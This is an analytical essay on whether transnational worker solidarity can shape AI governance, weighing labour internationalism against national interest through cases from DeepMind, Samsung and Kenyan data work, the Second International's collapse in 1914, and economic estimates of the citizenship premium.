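# Transnational worker solidarity and national identity in the governance of AI

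## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Labour internationalism is the view that workers of different countries should act together, against their own states if need be. Karl Marx and the socialist Internationals, associations of workers' organisations from several countries, made it a political programme, mostly with wages and wars in mind. Some trade unionists and technology workers now apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue, roughly, that a few firms and governments decide how AI develops, while the people who build it, make its chips, label its data or lose work to it live in many countries. On this view, workers might gain a say in its development by organising across borders. Nationalists answer that a worker's prospects depend mostly on the country he or she lives in. A firm-centred view holds that they depend mostly on the employer, because people at a winning company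 benefit from its success.

When workers, firms and states want different things from AI, it is hard to settle whose side a worker is on, as four examples show. The first is an engineer in London at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions asked a British government body in November 2026 to open the way to a recognition ballot there. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic newsletter article, reports that the organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. The second is a chip worker in South Korea who may receive a bonus of more than US$400,000, which Samsung Electronics agreed to pay some employees after protests, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). The third is a data labeller in Nairobi,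 who marks up the material from which AI systems learn. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found that this workforce often earns a few dollars a day. The fourth is a programmer in Hangzhou. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) describes how the government there pushes firms to adopt AI while its courts side with workers who lose their jobs to it.

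### The argument

The internationalist answer has four premises and a conclusion.

1. On the main stakes of AI, workers in different countries share more interests with each other than with their own state or firm.
2. They can come to see themselves that way.
3. They have power over how firms and states build and use AI.
4. They can organise across borders.
5. So transnational labour can, and should, have a part in governing AI.

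Premises (2), (3) and (4) are factual claims about how people form loyalties, what leverage workers have (from their place in production or from organising) and whether unions or looser networks can hold together over distance. Premise (1) is mostly factual, but what counts as a "main stake" depends on a judgement about what matters. If the main stake is a catastrophe that would kill everyone, workers share an interest in avoiding it, but so do shareholders and heads of government, which leaves no special reason for workers to side with each other. The premise is comparative, so it is most plausible for stakes where owners or governments stand to gain at workers' expense: pay, surveillance, control over the pace of automation and perhaps war.

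The "can" in the conclusion more or less follows from the premises, but the "should" needs a further premise about values, for example that people whose lives a technology changes deserve a say in it. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, gave Steinhorn a more practical reason, that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. That reason is partly factual and open to doubt, since people who see a technology up close may also have a stake in its success. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion on the grounds that voters elect governments and nobody outside a union elects its officers.

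Part of the conclusion could also hold even if some premises are false. If (4) is false, unions could still press governments and employers in their own countries. If (1) is false, engineers in one city might still stop a project because they think it is wrong.

### Which workers

A worker, for the purposes of the argument, is anyone who lives mainly by selling labour. The AI economy contains several kinds:

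- AI workers, meaning the researchers and engineers who design and train the systems.
- Other staff of technology firms, such as product managers, testers and customer support, along with the contractors who do similar jobs for lower pay and fewer benefits.
- Chip workers, at Samsung and its Korean rival SK hynix for instance.
- Data workers, who label data, rate outputs or moderate content, often through contractors abroad. They are not all in poor countries: the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which such workers research their own workplaces, has contributors in France and Germany as well as Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Brazil.
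- People in other trades whose jobs AI affects. Assembly workers at Hyundai Motor belong here; The Straits Times quotes their union's position that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement".

Deciding who counts as a tech worker is a political choice. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces and counted everyone from software engineers to gig workers as "tech workers". They note that organisers use the term this broadly to foster solidarity. That may be good tactics, but sharing a name is not evidence that these workers share interests, and most of the interviewees were full-time employees of technology companies.

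### Class and nation

Marx defined class by relation to production. Capitalists own the factories, machines and materials, while workers own little except their capacity to work, which they sell for a wage. By this standard the four people above belong to one class, since none of them owns the laboratory, the chip plant or the labelling platform. Some cases are less clear. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* that the company's production workers' unions voted in September 2026, by 57 per cent, to take half of their performance bonuses in company shares, so those workers now own a small part of their employer.

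The German sociologist Max Weber defined class by position in the market. People belong to the same class when their property or skills give them similar chances of income and of a good life. This definition separates the four into different classes. DeepMind's researchers have scarce skills, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries a good deal about losing them, while a labelling contractor can replace a labeller far more easily. Weber added that belonging to the same class gives people a possible basis for acting together, but they may never do so.

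So premise (1) looks natural to someone who thinks of class as Marx did and doubtful to someone who follows Weber. Neither definition can settle whether the premise is true, because both describe people's economic position and the premise is about what those people would gain or lose.

A nation is a large group whose members believe they belong together, usually because of a shared history, language or homeland, and who commonly claim the right to govern themselves. A state is a set of governing institutions. National identity means seeing oneself as a member of a nation and caring how it fares. The historian Benedict Anderson called nations "imagined communities" because most members will never meet, a description that fits an international working class equally well. A worker's nation can differ from the state that governs them. Sum and colleagues point out that many technology workers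 in the United States are foreigners on H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay to their employer. An Indian engineer in California may feel Indian, depend on an American visa and hesitate to oppose the firm that sponsors it.

### Interests, and how to tell whether two groups share one

A preference is what someone wants, while an interest is what would leave that person better off, whether or not they know it. The two often differ because people misjudge consequences. For example, a labeller may happily sign a strict non-disclosure agreement and later discover that it prevents her from comparing pay with anyone. The distinction is also dangerous, because an organiser or a government can use it to tell people that they are wrong about their own good. The only decent check on such claims is evidence about consequences.

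People also want things that have little to do with their own gain. According to Steinhorn, much of the impetus for the DeepMind union drive came from concern about the Israeli military's use of the company's technology in Gaza. This moral commitment may greatly influence what workers do, but it is weak evidence for premise (1), which concerns interests.

Interests are comparative. The philosopher Brian Barry argued in the 1960s that to call a policy "in someone's interest" is always to compare it with some other policy. This suggests a test: list the options actually available, and ask whether two groups would rank them alike, by what each stands to gain or lose. Take three options for the labelling work of a European AI firm. Governments could require the work to stay in Europe, they could set a modest pay floor wherever it takes place, or they could make no rule. Plausible rankings would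 be these:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data worker in Berlin | Work stays in Europe | Pay floor everywhere | No rule |
| Data worker in Nairobi | Pay floor everywhere | No rule | Work stays in Europe |
| The firm | No rule | Pay floor everywhere | Work stays in Europe |

Three options make three pairs to compare. The Kenyan and German data workers agree on one pair, since both prefer the pay floor to no rule. The Kenyan worker and the firm agree on two, since both would prefer either of the other options to confining the work to Europe. By this count, the Kenyan worker agrees more with the firm than with the German worker. Without the European option, only the choice between the pay floor and no rule remains, and there the two workers agree with each other and disagree with the firm.

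The illustration is invented, and a careful version would weight each pair by how much is at stake. It also assumes a floor low enough that the work stays in Nairobi; if the floor were high, the Kenyan worker might prefer no rule. Still, it shows that whether workers share an interest depends partly on which options are offered, and therefore on who offers them.

Workers with similar incomes do not necessarily share interests. If the United States barred a Chinese memory-chip maker from buying advanced equipment, the ban would protect the job of an engineer at Samsung, its competitor, and threaten the job of an engineer on the same salary at the Chinese firm. The first engineer would therefore prefer the ban, and the second would oppose it. Workers with the same employer can also have conflicting interests. The South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers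 as anger, feud mount* (2026) describes a hundredfold gap in compensation between Samsung's chip and device workers. The two groups are rivals over how to divide the company's profits, although both may gain from a larger share for employees as a whole.

### Solidarity

A shared interest is not enough to move people to act, so the argument also relies on solidarity, a willingness to make sacrifices for others in a group in the expectation that they would do the same. *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) traces the word to the Roman law obligation *in solidum*, under which each signatory to a contract was liable for the debts of all.

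Sympathy is a feeling and requires no sacrifice. Someone in London who reads about a Kenyan labeller's insomnia and feels sorry has shown sympathy. Altruism involves a sacrifice but expects no return, such as a donation to the labeller's medical bills. Solidarity would be closer to the Londoner refusing overtime during a labellers' strike, and the labellers refusing work that the firm diverts to them during a strike in London. The sacrifices need not be equal in money, which matters because the two groups' pay differs.

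Philosophers disagree about whether solidarity must be reciprocal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes solidarity *among* the members of a group, which is roughly mutual, from solidarity *with* outsiders, which can run one way. Andrea Sangiovanni accepts only the mutual kind, which he defines as joint action in which people set out to overcome some adversity, trust each other to play their part and commit to sharing each other's fate. Avery Kolers takes nearly the opposite view, that the core of solidarity is deference, with outsiders taking up whatever cause the disadvantaged group sets. *What is the Point of Solidarity?* (Viehoff, 2025) proposes instead to define solidarity by its function, as a practice that brings people's moral and personal reasons into greater harmony.

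The mutual sense excludes some conduct that activists would call solidarity, but it fits the argument best, because an alliance in which only one side makes sacrifices is unlikely to survive a long dispute. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan civil-society organisations served formal notice on Teleperformance, a French call-centre and digital-services company, over the rights of its Kenyan staff, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The action crosses a border and has a common target, but it is hard to classify as solidarity in the mutual sense, because the Kenyan staff have not yet had occasion to support French colleagues in return.

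### AI governance, powerful AI and the AI race

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and habits that determine who may build AI, how, and for what uses. It includes laws, treaties, company policies, court rulings and collective agreements. A Hangzhou court took part in AI governance when it ordered a firm to pay 261,695 yuan to a quality-control supervisor whom the firm had replaced with AI. Sina's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026) reports that the court considered a technical upgrade a company's own choice and no excuse for breaking a contract. There is disagreement about how far workers' bargaining is part of governance. By Steinhorn's account, DeepMind's legal position is that staff may negotiate over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

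Powerful AI means AI that can do most of the work skilled people do, with correspondingly large military and political consequences. It raises the stakes of governance because whoever controls such systems could do without much of the labour that firms and armies now depend on. It also puts a time limit on premise (3). DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can say that AI has made researchers replaceable too.

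The AI race is the rivalry between states or firms, chiefly in the United States and China, to be first or strongest in AI. It gives the nationalist the best reason to doubt premise (1), because if losing the race would leave a whole country poorer or less safe, its workers would lose too. Critics suspect that companies exaggerate the rivalry for their own ends. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology firms, documented in about 2023 how industry and security officials invoked China to oppose antitrust and privacy laws and to seek public money. Its examples include a warning in Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The institute also observed that Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants at the time, which makes the warning less convincing. This is good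 evidence that firms find the race useful, but it does not show that the race is imaginary, and governments have since acted as though it were real.

China's treatment of its engineers is the clearest example. Beijing has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026, and by September some executives' close relatives also needed permission, according to InternetUA's *Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям зі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that separate rules, which took effect on 15 September, allow exit bans on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security". An ordinary programmer in Hangzhou is probably not a target, but Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that officials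 can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily, so a programmer who wanted to organise with colleagues abroad could not be sure what the state would tolerate.

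## The argument that workers' interests cross borders, and its failure in 1914

Marx and Engels made a famous statement of labour internationalism in the *Manifesto of the Communist Party*, published in early 1848. Critics had accused communists of wanting to abolish countries. Marx and Engels replied that "the working men have no country" and that nobody can take from workers what they do not have.

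In *The Communist Manifesto*, the sentence "The working men have no country" is more a complaint than a claim about how workers feel or ought to feel. Few European workers could vote when Marx and Engels wrote it, and the two men believed that wages hovered around the minimum that keeps a labourer alive. On this view, a country belonged to the people who owned and governed it. Marx and Engels immediately qualified the slogan by adding that workers must first win political power and make themselves the nation, so the working class is "itself national, though not in the bourgeois sense of the word". In the first chapter, they describe the workers' struggle as national in form to begin with, because the workers of each country have to deal with their own owners first.

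But if workers have no country because they have no power in it, they may gain one when they get the vote. Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist who wanted to update Marx's ideas, drew that conclusion in 1899. He thought the slogan that workers have no country had been true of workers in the 1840s, who had no rights, but was much less true of German voters in his own day.

### The reasoning behind the slogan

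The argument rests on workers' economic interests, whatever they feel about their country. Owners trade and invest all over the world in search of new markets and cheap labour. Workers compete with each other for jobs, which keeps wages down. Once employers can hire or buy abroad, that competition crosses borders, and a union that wins a rise in one country may see the work move to another. London trade unionists complained of a similar problem to French workers in 1863. Whenever the Londoners asked for shorter hours or better pay, their employers threatened to bring over cheaper men from the continent. The First International grew out of such contacts a year later. If competition between workers holds wages down, workers have to agree not to undercut each other, and the agreement has to cover every country where employers can hire or buy. Marx and Engels therefore counted united action,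 "of the leading civilised countries at least", among the first conditions of the workers' emancipation.

Later socialists applied the same reasoning to war. Workers supplied most of the soldiers and paid much of the tax, while the gains in markets and territory went to others. Lenin (1908) argued in *Militant Militarism and the Anti-Militarist Tactics of Social-Democracy* that ruling classes also used armies at home to suppress workers' economic and political movements. A larger army was therefore bad for workers even if it never fought abroad.

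Marx and Engels expected commerce to wear away hostility between peoples. They were wrong, since trade grew enormously over the next sixty years and the hostility survived. A less obvious weakness in their argument is the assumption that competition leads workers to act together, because cheap labour abroad gives workers a reason to keep foreigners out as well as a reason to organise with them.

Delegates argued about this at the Stuttgart congress of the Second International, the federation of socialist parties and unions that began in 1889. According to Marxists Internet Archive's *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907*, Morris Hillquit of the Socialist Party of America proposed limits on the immigration of Chinese and Japanese workers. He denied any racial prejudice and explained that the Chinese had "lagged too far behind to be organized". The delegates rejected his resolution and recommended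 that unions admit immigrants for modest fees and let members transfer freely between countries' unions. Either policy could protect wages, at least for existing workers, and a worker's choice between them depends a good deal on whether he thinks the foreigners can organise.

### Seven years of resolutions against war

The same congress, with 884 delegates from 25 countries, had to choose among four drafts on what workers should do if their governments went to war. August Bebel, leader of the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), the strongest party in the International, condemned militarism in general terms but proposed no particular action. Jean Jaurès and Édouard Vaillant, speaking for most of the French, wanted a general strike. Gustave Hervé, also French, wanted insurrection and military disobedience. Guesde (1907), in *Motion on militarism and war*, argued that all such campaigns distracted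 workers from winning political power, without which nobody could end militarism.

Hervé had few followers even in France. The Spectator's *The International Socialist Congress at Stuttgart, which concluded its meetings* (1907) reported that French socialists had recently voted, by 251 to 23, that citizens have a duty to defend their country against attack. Bebel denounced Hervé's doctrine as a danger to peace, and had said that he would shoulder a rifle against Russia. So seven years before the war, leading socialists in both France and Germany already accepted an exception for self-defence, which any government could use if it could present its war as defensive.

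The delegates unanimously passed Bebel's draft, which Rosa Luxemburg, Lenin and Julius Martov had strengthened with amendments. If war threatened, the parties were to do all they could to prevent it, by whatever means they thought most effective. If it broke out anyway, they were to work to end it quickly and use the crisis to hasten the fall of capitalist rule. The historian Marcel Liebman blames the resolution's vagueness on the German socialists, who he says made sure that the International passed only resolutions "revolutionary in sentiment and ambiguous as to practical proposals".

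The delegates had some grounds for confidence. In 1905 Swedish workers had mobilised against an attack on Norway, which had just declared independence from Sweden, and in the same year Austrian and Italian socialists had met at Trieste to plan a joint response in case their states went to war. British and French unions had made contact after the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a colonial stand-off in Sudan. The resolution lists these as successes, but the congress was judging its own achievements, and the governments had reasons of their own to avoid those wars.

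Vaillant and the British socialist Keir Hardie revived the idea of a general strike against war at the International's Copenhagen congress in 1910. They wanted the International to name such a strike, especially in arms manufacture and transport, as a particularly effective means of preventing war. According to Marxists Internet Archive's *Copenhagen Congress, August 28–September 3, 1910*, a commission rejected the proposal by 131 to 51, and the congress referred it for study.

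Haupt (1972), in *Socialism and the Great War*, reconstructed the objections to the proposed strike from police reports and the archives of the International's bureau in Brussels. The most interesting came from the Germans, who argued that a strike would "ensure the defeat of the country whose proletariat is the best organized", to the advantage of the least socialist country, plainly meaning Germany and Russia. They also feared that endorsing a strike would give their government a pretext for emergency laws against the party. Carl Legien, who led the German trade unions, wanted the party to openly oppose strike propaganda at home. British unions were mostly indifferent and returned only eight of the hundreds of questionnaires sent to them about the proposal.

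In November 1912, during the First Balkan War, 545 delegates from 22 countries met in Basel at short notice. They adopted a manifesto, reproduced in full in Marxists Internet Archive's *Basel Congress, November 24–25, 1912*, that gave each national movement its own task. Austrian socialists, for example, were to prevent an attack on Serbia, and German, French and British socialists were to keep their governments neutral. The delegates also threatened revolution, calling the rulers' fear of it "an essential guarantee of peace" and reminding them that the Franco-German war had led to the Paris Commune of 1871. But they still named no method, and the threat could work only as long as governments believed it.

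Many socialist leaders relaxed after Basel. Haupt describes a June 1914 report by the Dutch socialist Willem Vliegen for the next congress, due in Vienna that August, which found no "real and tangible interests that could justify a war". The French socialists were less sure, and in mid-July their party voted by 1,690 to 1,174 for a new motion by Jaurès. It called for a simultaneous general strike in all the countries concerned, organised by workers before war began, to force their governments into arbitration. In answer to the German objection, Jaurès explained that simultaneous action would protect "the most generous nations" from weakening their own defences by acting alone. He hoped to win the argument in Vienna.

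### The last week of July, and 4 August

The Vienna congress never met. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. German socialists had been demonstrating for peace since the day before, with 60,000 people at one rally in Berlin, and on 29 July the International's leaders gathered in Brussels for an emergency session. Hugo Haase, joint chairman of the SPD, told them that "Germany must not intervene even if Russia does". On the same day Albert Südekum, an SPD deputy, wrote to the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to confirm that the party planned no general or partial strike and no sabotage. Haupt could not establish whether Haase knew. The Brussels meeting decided little, and according to Karl Kautsky, the SPD's chief theorist, nobody there asked what the parties should do if war broke out before the congress.

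A French nationalist shot Jaurès dead on 31 July. That evening the leaders of the CGT, the main French union federation, gave up the idea of a general strike, and the French interior minister seems to have heard at once. At one in the morning he telegraphed his officials not to arrest the three or four thousand militants on the state's list of people to detain at mobilisation. Bethmann Hollweg had already told the Prussian cabinet that there was little to fear from the SPD. On 1 August Germany and France both mobilised, and the International's secretary postponed the congress until further notice.

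The German socialist deputies then had to decide whether to vote for war credits, the loans that would pay for the army. A note to Haase's *Stellungnahme der SPD-Reichstagsfraktion* (1914) records that they voted 78 to 14 in private to approve them, with Haase opposed. His colleagues still made him read out their reasons in parliament on 4 August. In *The Socialists Support the War*, Haase (1914) blamed imperialist policies for the war but justified support for it as defence against Russian despotism. The whole group then voted for the credits.

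According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *1914—The Collapse of the Second International*, the main workers' parties in the other countries at war quickly followed, except in Russia and Serbia, and the International's president joined the Belgian government. Kautsky concluded that November that the International "is not an effective tool in wartime". Luxemburg was harsher, and the socialist website Counterfire quotes her remark that the International's leaders had rewritten the call of 1848 to tell proletarians to "unite in peace time and cut each other's throats in wartime".

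A minority of socialists still opposed the war. In September 1915 the Swiss socialist Robert Grimm brought some of them together in Zimmerwald, a village near Bern, under the pretence of an ornithologists' meeting. 1914-1918-online's *Zimmerwald Conference* gives 38 participants from ten countries, while Riddell (2015), in *Zimmerwald 1915*, counts 42 from eleven. In *The Zimmerwald Manifesto* (1915), which Leon Trotsky drafted, the participants accused socialist leaders of ignoring the obligations they had accepted at Stuttgart, Copenhagen and Basel. They disagreed about what to do. Lenin and his allies accepted the manifesto but complained, in Sotsial-Demokrat's *International Socialist Conference at Zimmerwald* (1915), that it gave no clear guidance on how to fight against the war.

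### Why the parties supported the war

Haupt distinguishes the International's failure to prevent a war, which was clear by 1 August, from its largest party's decision to support one on 4 August. People often treat the two as one event. The failure is easier to explain than the support, since the parties had no agreed plan and only a few days to make one.

Workers' solidarity across borders failed in 1914 partly because mobilisation changed their options. Until then, workers in Germany and France could compare peace with war, and most would surely have preferred peace. Once mobilisation began, the alternatives were victory and defeat, so a metalworker in Berlin and one in Paris wanted opposite outcomes. 1914 is therefore weak evidence against the premise that workers share interests across borders, at least on whether to have a war at all. It does show that governments can very quickly take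 away the option that workers on both sides prefer.

Lenin argued during the war that imperial powers earned extra profits from colonies and foreign investments, and that their capitalists used some of the money to buy off a "labour aristocracy" of union officials and better-paid workers, who then led the movement in each country into supporting its own state. People sometimes say similar things today about highly paid technology workers. Lenin's argument finds some support in the Stuttgart congress, where a commission endorsed a socialist version of colonial policy and the full congress overturned it by only 127 votes to 108.

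During the war, the best-paid workers were often the most rebellious and the poorest the most loyal, the reverse of what Lenin's argument implies. Skilled metalworkers led strikes in Berlin, Glasgow and Petrograd. Germany's colonies also earned far too little to bribe a movement the size of the SPD. In a 1922 brief for Soviet delegates, which Haupt quotes, Lenin called ordinary workers' organisations "utterly helpless in the face of an actually impending war" and expected the overwhelming majority of working people to side with their own bourgeoisie whenever the defence of the country came up. He was conceding that such loyalty would extend far beyond a labour aristocracy.

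The British historian E. H. Carr, in *Nationalism and After* (1945), gave a less sinister explanation of workers' stake in the nation. He argued that in the nineteenth century the nation had belonged to the middle class, and socialism could be international because workers got so little from their state. Then the state gave them votes, schools and social insurance, and by 1914 they understood that they benefited from supporting it. Carr did not treat them as dupes. In a way he accepted Marx and Engels's claim that workers had no country, and argued that these workers had begun to acquire one. He made an exception for Russia, where workers had received much less.

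Carr's account has trouble explaining the timing. German workers had the same votes and insurance in 1914 as in 1912, when their leaders went to Basel. The difference in 1914 was that an enemy had appeared at the frontier. In a 1911 article that Haupt quotes, Kautsky had written that if people could blame a war on their neighbour's villainy, the whole population would passionately want to protect its borders, and even internationalists would become patriots first. Bethmann Hollweg understood this. On 26 July 1914 he told Haase that the SPD must do nothing to give Russia an excuse for aggression, and because he knew how much German socialists hated the tsar, he took care to make the war look like self-defence.

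A rough comparison of countries helps to separate the two accounts.

| | What the main socialist or labour party did | What workers had from the state | Threat of invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Voted for war credits | Equal male vote for parliament, insurance since the 1880s | Strong fear of Russia |
| France | Supported the war | Male vote since 1848, modest pensions | Strong, then actual |
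| Belgium | Joined the government | Extra votes for richer men, little insurance | Actual |
| Britain | Labour mostly in favour, with a minority against | Votes for most men, national insurance from 1911 | Slight |
| Russia | Refused war credits | Very unequal vote, little insurance | Considerable |
| Serbia | Voted against war credits | Fairly wide male vote, little insurance | Actual |
| Italy (1915) | Opposed joining the war | Wide male vote from 1912, some insurance | Slight until Italy itself attacked |

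Carr's account fits Germany, France, Britain and Russia, but fits Belgium and Italy less well. Fear of invasion fits Germany, France, Belgium and Italy, but fits Russia and Serbia less well. The two together explain more than either alone, because support was firmest where workers had something to lose and believed that a foreign army was about to take it. Serbia remains a partial exception, although its socialists had only two deputies. The table records what parties did, which is not quite the same as what workers wanted. Most Russian reservists, for example, answered the call-up whatever their deputies thought.

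Before the war, two Marxist theorists disagreed about how strong national feeling would prove. Otto Bauer, an Austrian, defined a nation in 1907 as people whom a common fate has bound into a community of character. He thought workers were still mostly outside the national culture but that schooling and shorter hours would bring them into it, so nations would mean more to them as their lives improved. Luxemburg, who had grown up in Russian Poland, replied in 1908 and 1909 that no nation was a single body with a single will, because its classes wanted different things. If she was right, class conflict should have kept national loyalty weak. By Haupt's account, she admitted after August 1914 that the International, and she most of all, had neglected the force of nationalism. Bauer was closer to right, but his theory was about slow change and cannot explain why the turn came in the first days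 of August. He had, however, warned in 1912 that a revolution is never less feasible than at the start of a war.

Many workers seem to have gone to war reluctantly. Haupt quotes one witness who remembered horror-stricken working-class crowds and the silent sadness of peasants. Later studies, by Jean-Jacques Becker on France and Jeffrey Verhey on Germany, found more resignation than enthusiasm, with much of the cheering coming from students and the urban middle class. Haupt suspects that the wave of nationalism was largely a consequence of the socialists' collapse on 1 August, rather than its cause, as historians have assumed. He also thinks that anti-war feeling rose with the strikes and high prices of 1910 to 1912 and ebbed as strikes declined after 1913. This link between strikes and anti-war feeling is plausible for Germany but less so for Britain, where strikes remained frequent until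 the war and Labour supported the war anyway.

The German objection at Copenhagen helps explain why so few workers tried to stop the war while they still could, even though many were merely resigned to it. A strike on one side only would have helped the other side's army, so nobody could safely strike without assurance that workers across the border would do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Jaurès's motion addressed it directly, but he had no commitment from the Germans. When Legien met French union leaders in Brussels on 27 July, he told them that the Germans would defend themselves if war came.

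Lack of assurance probably does not fully explain the failure. Some of the leaders did not want to strike, whether or not workers abroad joined them. Südekum wrote his letter to the chancellor during the Brussels meeting, before he could know what the French would do. Many leaders also feared for the organisations they had built. Hendrik de Man, who interpreted at Brussels, recalled that the delegates talked above all about this threat: closed offices, a muzzled press, even the army requisitioning the party newspaper's delivery vans. The SPD had lived under emergency laws from 1878 to 1890, and by 1914 it had far more to lose. Its offices and newspapers gave it power in peacetime, but the state could threaten to take them away.

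The evidence therefore favours Carr's explanation, that workers had a stake in the state, combined with fear of invasion. Lenin's explanation, that some workers had been bribed, adds rather little. Fear of repression and the lack of assurance that workers in other countries would also act explain a separate fact, that there was almost no attempt to stop the war in the last week of July.

### When workers did refuse

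Workers have sometimes acted against wars and regimes abroad, occasionally with success. In May 1920, London dockers discovered that the ship *Jolly George* was to carry munitions to Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia. They refused to load it, with their union's backing, and the men who supplied its coal joined them. The owners had to put the munitions back on the quay.

In November 1938, dockers at Port Kembla, Australia, refused to load pig iron for Japan, which was then invading China. They held out for about ten weeks, during which the steel company shut its works and laid off thousands of people. They loaded the ship in return for a government promise to review the trade. The dockers sympathised with the Chinese, but they also warned that the iron might come back to Australia as bombs, so internationalists and nationalists could both support the refusal.

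The best-known case began in March 1974, when Bob Fulton, an engine inspector at the Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, Scotland, recognised engines from the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunters. Jets of that type had bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during the coup of the previous September. Fulton refused to work on the engines, and his colleagues did the same. The engines sat in crates in the yard until 1978, when lorries took them away at night. The refusal deprived the air force of those engines for four years, although Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship lasted until 1990.

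In San Francisco in 1984, dockers unloaded a ship but left its South African cargo on board for eleven days in protest against apartheid, until a court order ended the action.

These workers had advantages that those of 1914 lacked. Their own country was not fighting the government they opposed, so nobody could tell them that stopping work would let an enemy in. A few dozen or a few hundred people controlled something hard to replace, such as a berth or a repair shop, so they could act effectively without trusting anyone abroad to strike on the same day. They risked their wages and sometimes their jobs, but not execution. These advantages also limit the cases as evidence for labour internationalism. The Scottish engineers gained nothing and could expect no return from Chile, so their action was closer to altruism than to mutual solidarity. It shows that workers at the right point in a supply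 chain have power and that some will use it for strangers, but it does not show whether they share interests with those strangers.

The nearest thing to the strike Jaurès had wanted came in August 1920, three months after the *Jolly George*. The Red Army was approaching Warsaw, and the British government seemed ready to intervene on Poland's side. The Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress set up a Council of Action and threatened a general strike, backed by hundreds of local councils. This time the movement was trying to stop its own government from entering a war. Britain faced no threat of invasion and had lost some 700,000 soldiers in the previous war. Historians disagree about how much the strike threat mattered. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, had little desire for another war, and the Polish victory outside Warsaw removed the reason to intervene before anybody had to strike.

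## What workers gain from their own country

E. H. Carr thought that European workers supported their states in 1914 because they had begun to benefit from them. Economists can now roughly estimate such benefits, and they are large. A bus driver in Stockholm earns many times as much as a bus driver in Kinshasa for much the same work, and would lose most of the difference by doing the job there. So workers have a strong material reason to care how their own country does, including in AI. This is the most serious objection to premise (1), the claim that workers share more interests with workers abroad than with their own state or firm.

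### The citizenship premium

The citizenship premium is the extra income a person has from living in a rich country rather than a poor one, other things equal. Branko Milanovic, the economist who coined the term, explained how he estimated it in a column for VoxEU. He took household surveys from 118 countries in and around 2008, ranked the people in each country by household income per head, and divided them into 100 equal groups. He then calculated the average income of each of the 11,800 groups in dollars adjusted for local prices. When he used a regression to predict a group's income from its country alone, country accounted for more than two-thirds of the variation.

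The regression also estimates each country's premium over Congo, the poorest in the data. In the column, the American premium is 355 per cent. This cannot be an ordinary percentage, because Americans would then be only four and a half times as rich as the Congolese. In his book *Global Inequality* (2016), Milanovic puts the ratio at 93 to 1.

The premium varies with a person's place in the income distribution. Sweden's premium is larger for the poorest tenth of Swedes than for those near the top, because Sweden shares its income more equally than Congo does. In Brazil, which is very unequal, the rich have the larger premium. Living in Sweden therefore accounts for a larger share of a Swedish cleaner's income than of a Swedish executive's, which fits Carr's view. In *Global Income Inequality in Numbers*, Milanovic calculated that the poorest 5 per cent of Danes had higher incomes than about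 90 per cent of the world's people, while the richest 5 per cent of Ugandans were no higher than the 65th percentile.

These comparisons do not control for schooling, age and the many other ways in which Danes and Ugandans differ. Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett controlled for more of these differences in *The Place Premium* (2008). They compared workers in the United States with workers in 42 other countries who had the same country of birth, schooling, experience and sex, and then adjusted for the likelihood that migrants are more able than people who stay. In the typical case, a Bolivian could earn 2.7 times as much in real terms by working in the United States. For a Nigerian the figure was 8.4. These ratios are far smaller than 93, but even the Bolivian's gain is a rise of 170 per cent, which few strikes have won.

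Milanovic calls the premium a rent because people get it mostly by birth rather than by effort (97 per cent of the world's population live in the country where they were born). People who hold a rent usually want to protect it, and workers in rich countries may fear that immigrants will reduce theirs. But many of the choices that AI raises do not affect the premium. A ban on secretly monitoring office staff, for example, would help both Swedish and Congolese clerks without moving any money between them. The premium counts against premise (1) mainly where a policy changes who may live in a rich country or how much of the world's income goes there.

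### How much inequality lies between countries

To compare the importance of country and class, economists split the world's income inequality into a part between countries and a part within them. A common tool is the mean log deviation, L, one of two indices that come from the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil. To calculate it, divide the world's average income by each person's income, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over everybody. L is zero if all incomes are equal and rises as they spread out. It splits exactly into two sums:

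L = Σ p_c L_c + Σ p_c ln(μ / μ_c)

Here c stands for a country and Σ means adding up over all countries. For each country, p_c is its share of the world's population, L_c is the same index calculated for its people alone, and μ_c is its average income, while μ is the world's average income. The sum on the left is the average inequality within countries. The sum on the right is the inequality that would remain if everyone earned their country's average.

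Suppose the world has two countries with equal populations, and 90 per cent of the people in each are workers and 10 per cent are owners. In the rich country a worker gets 40 and an owner 240, for an average of 60. In the poor country a worker gets 8 and an owner 48, for an average of 12, so the world's average is 36. Inequality within the rich country is 0.9 ln(60/40) + 0.1 ln(60/240), or about 0.226. It is the same in the poor country, because owners there also get six times as much as workers. Inequality between the countries is 0.5 ln(36/60) + 0.5 ln(36/12), or about 0.294, which is 56.5 per cent of the total.

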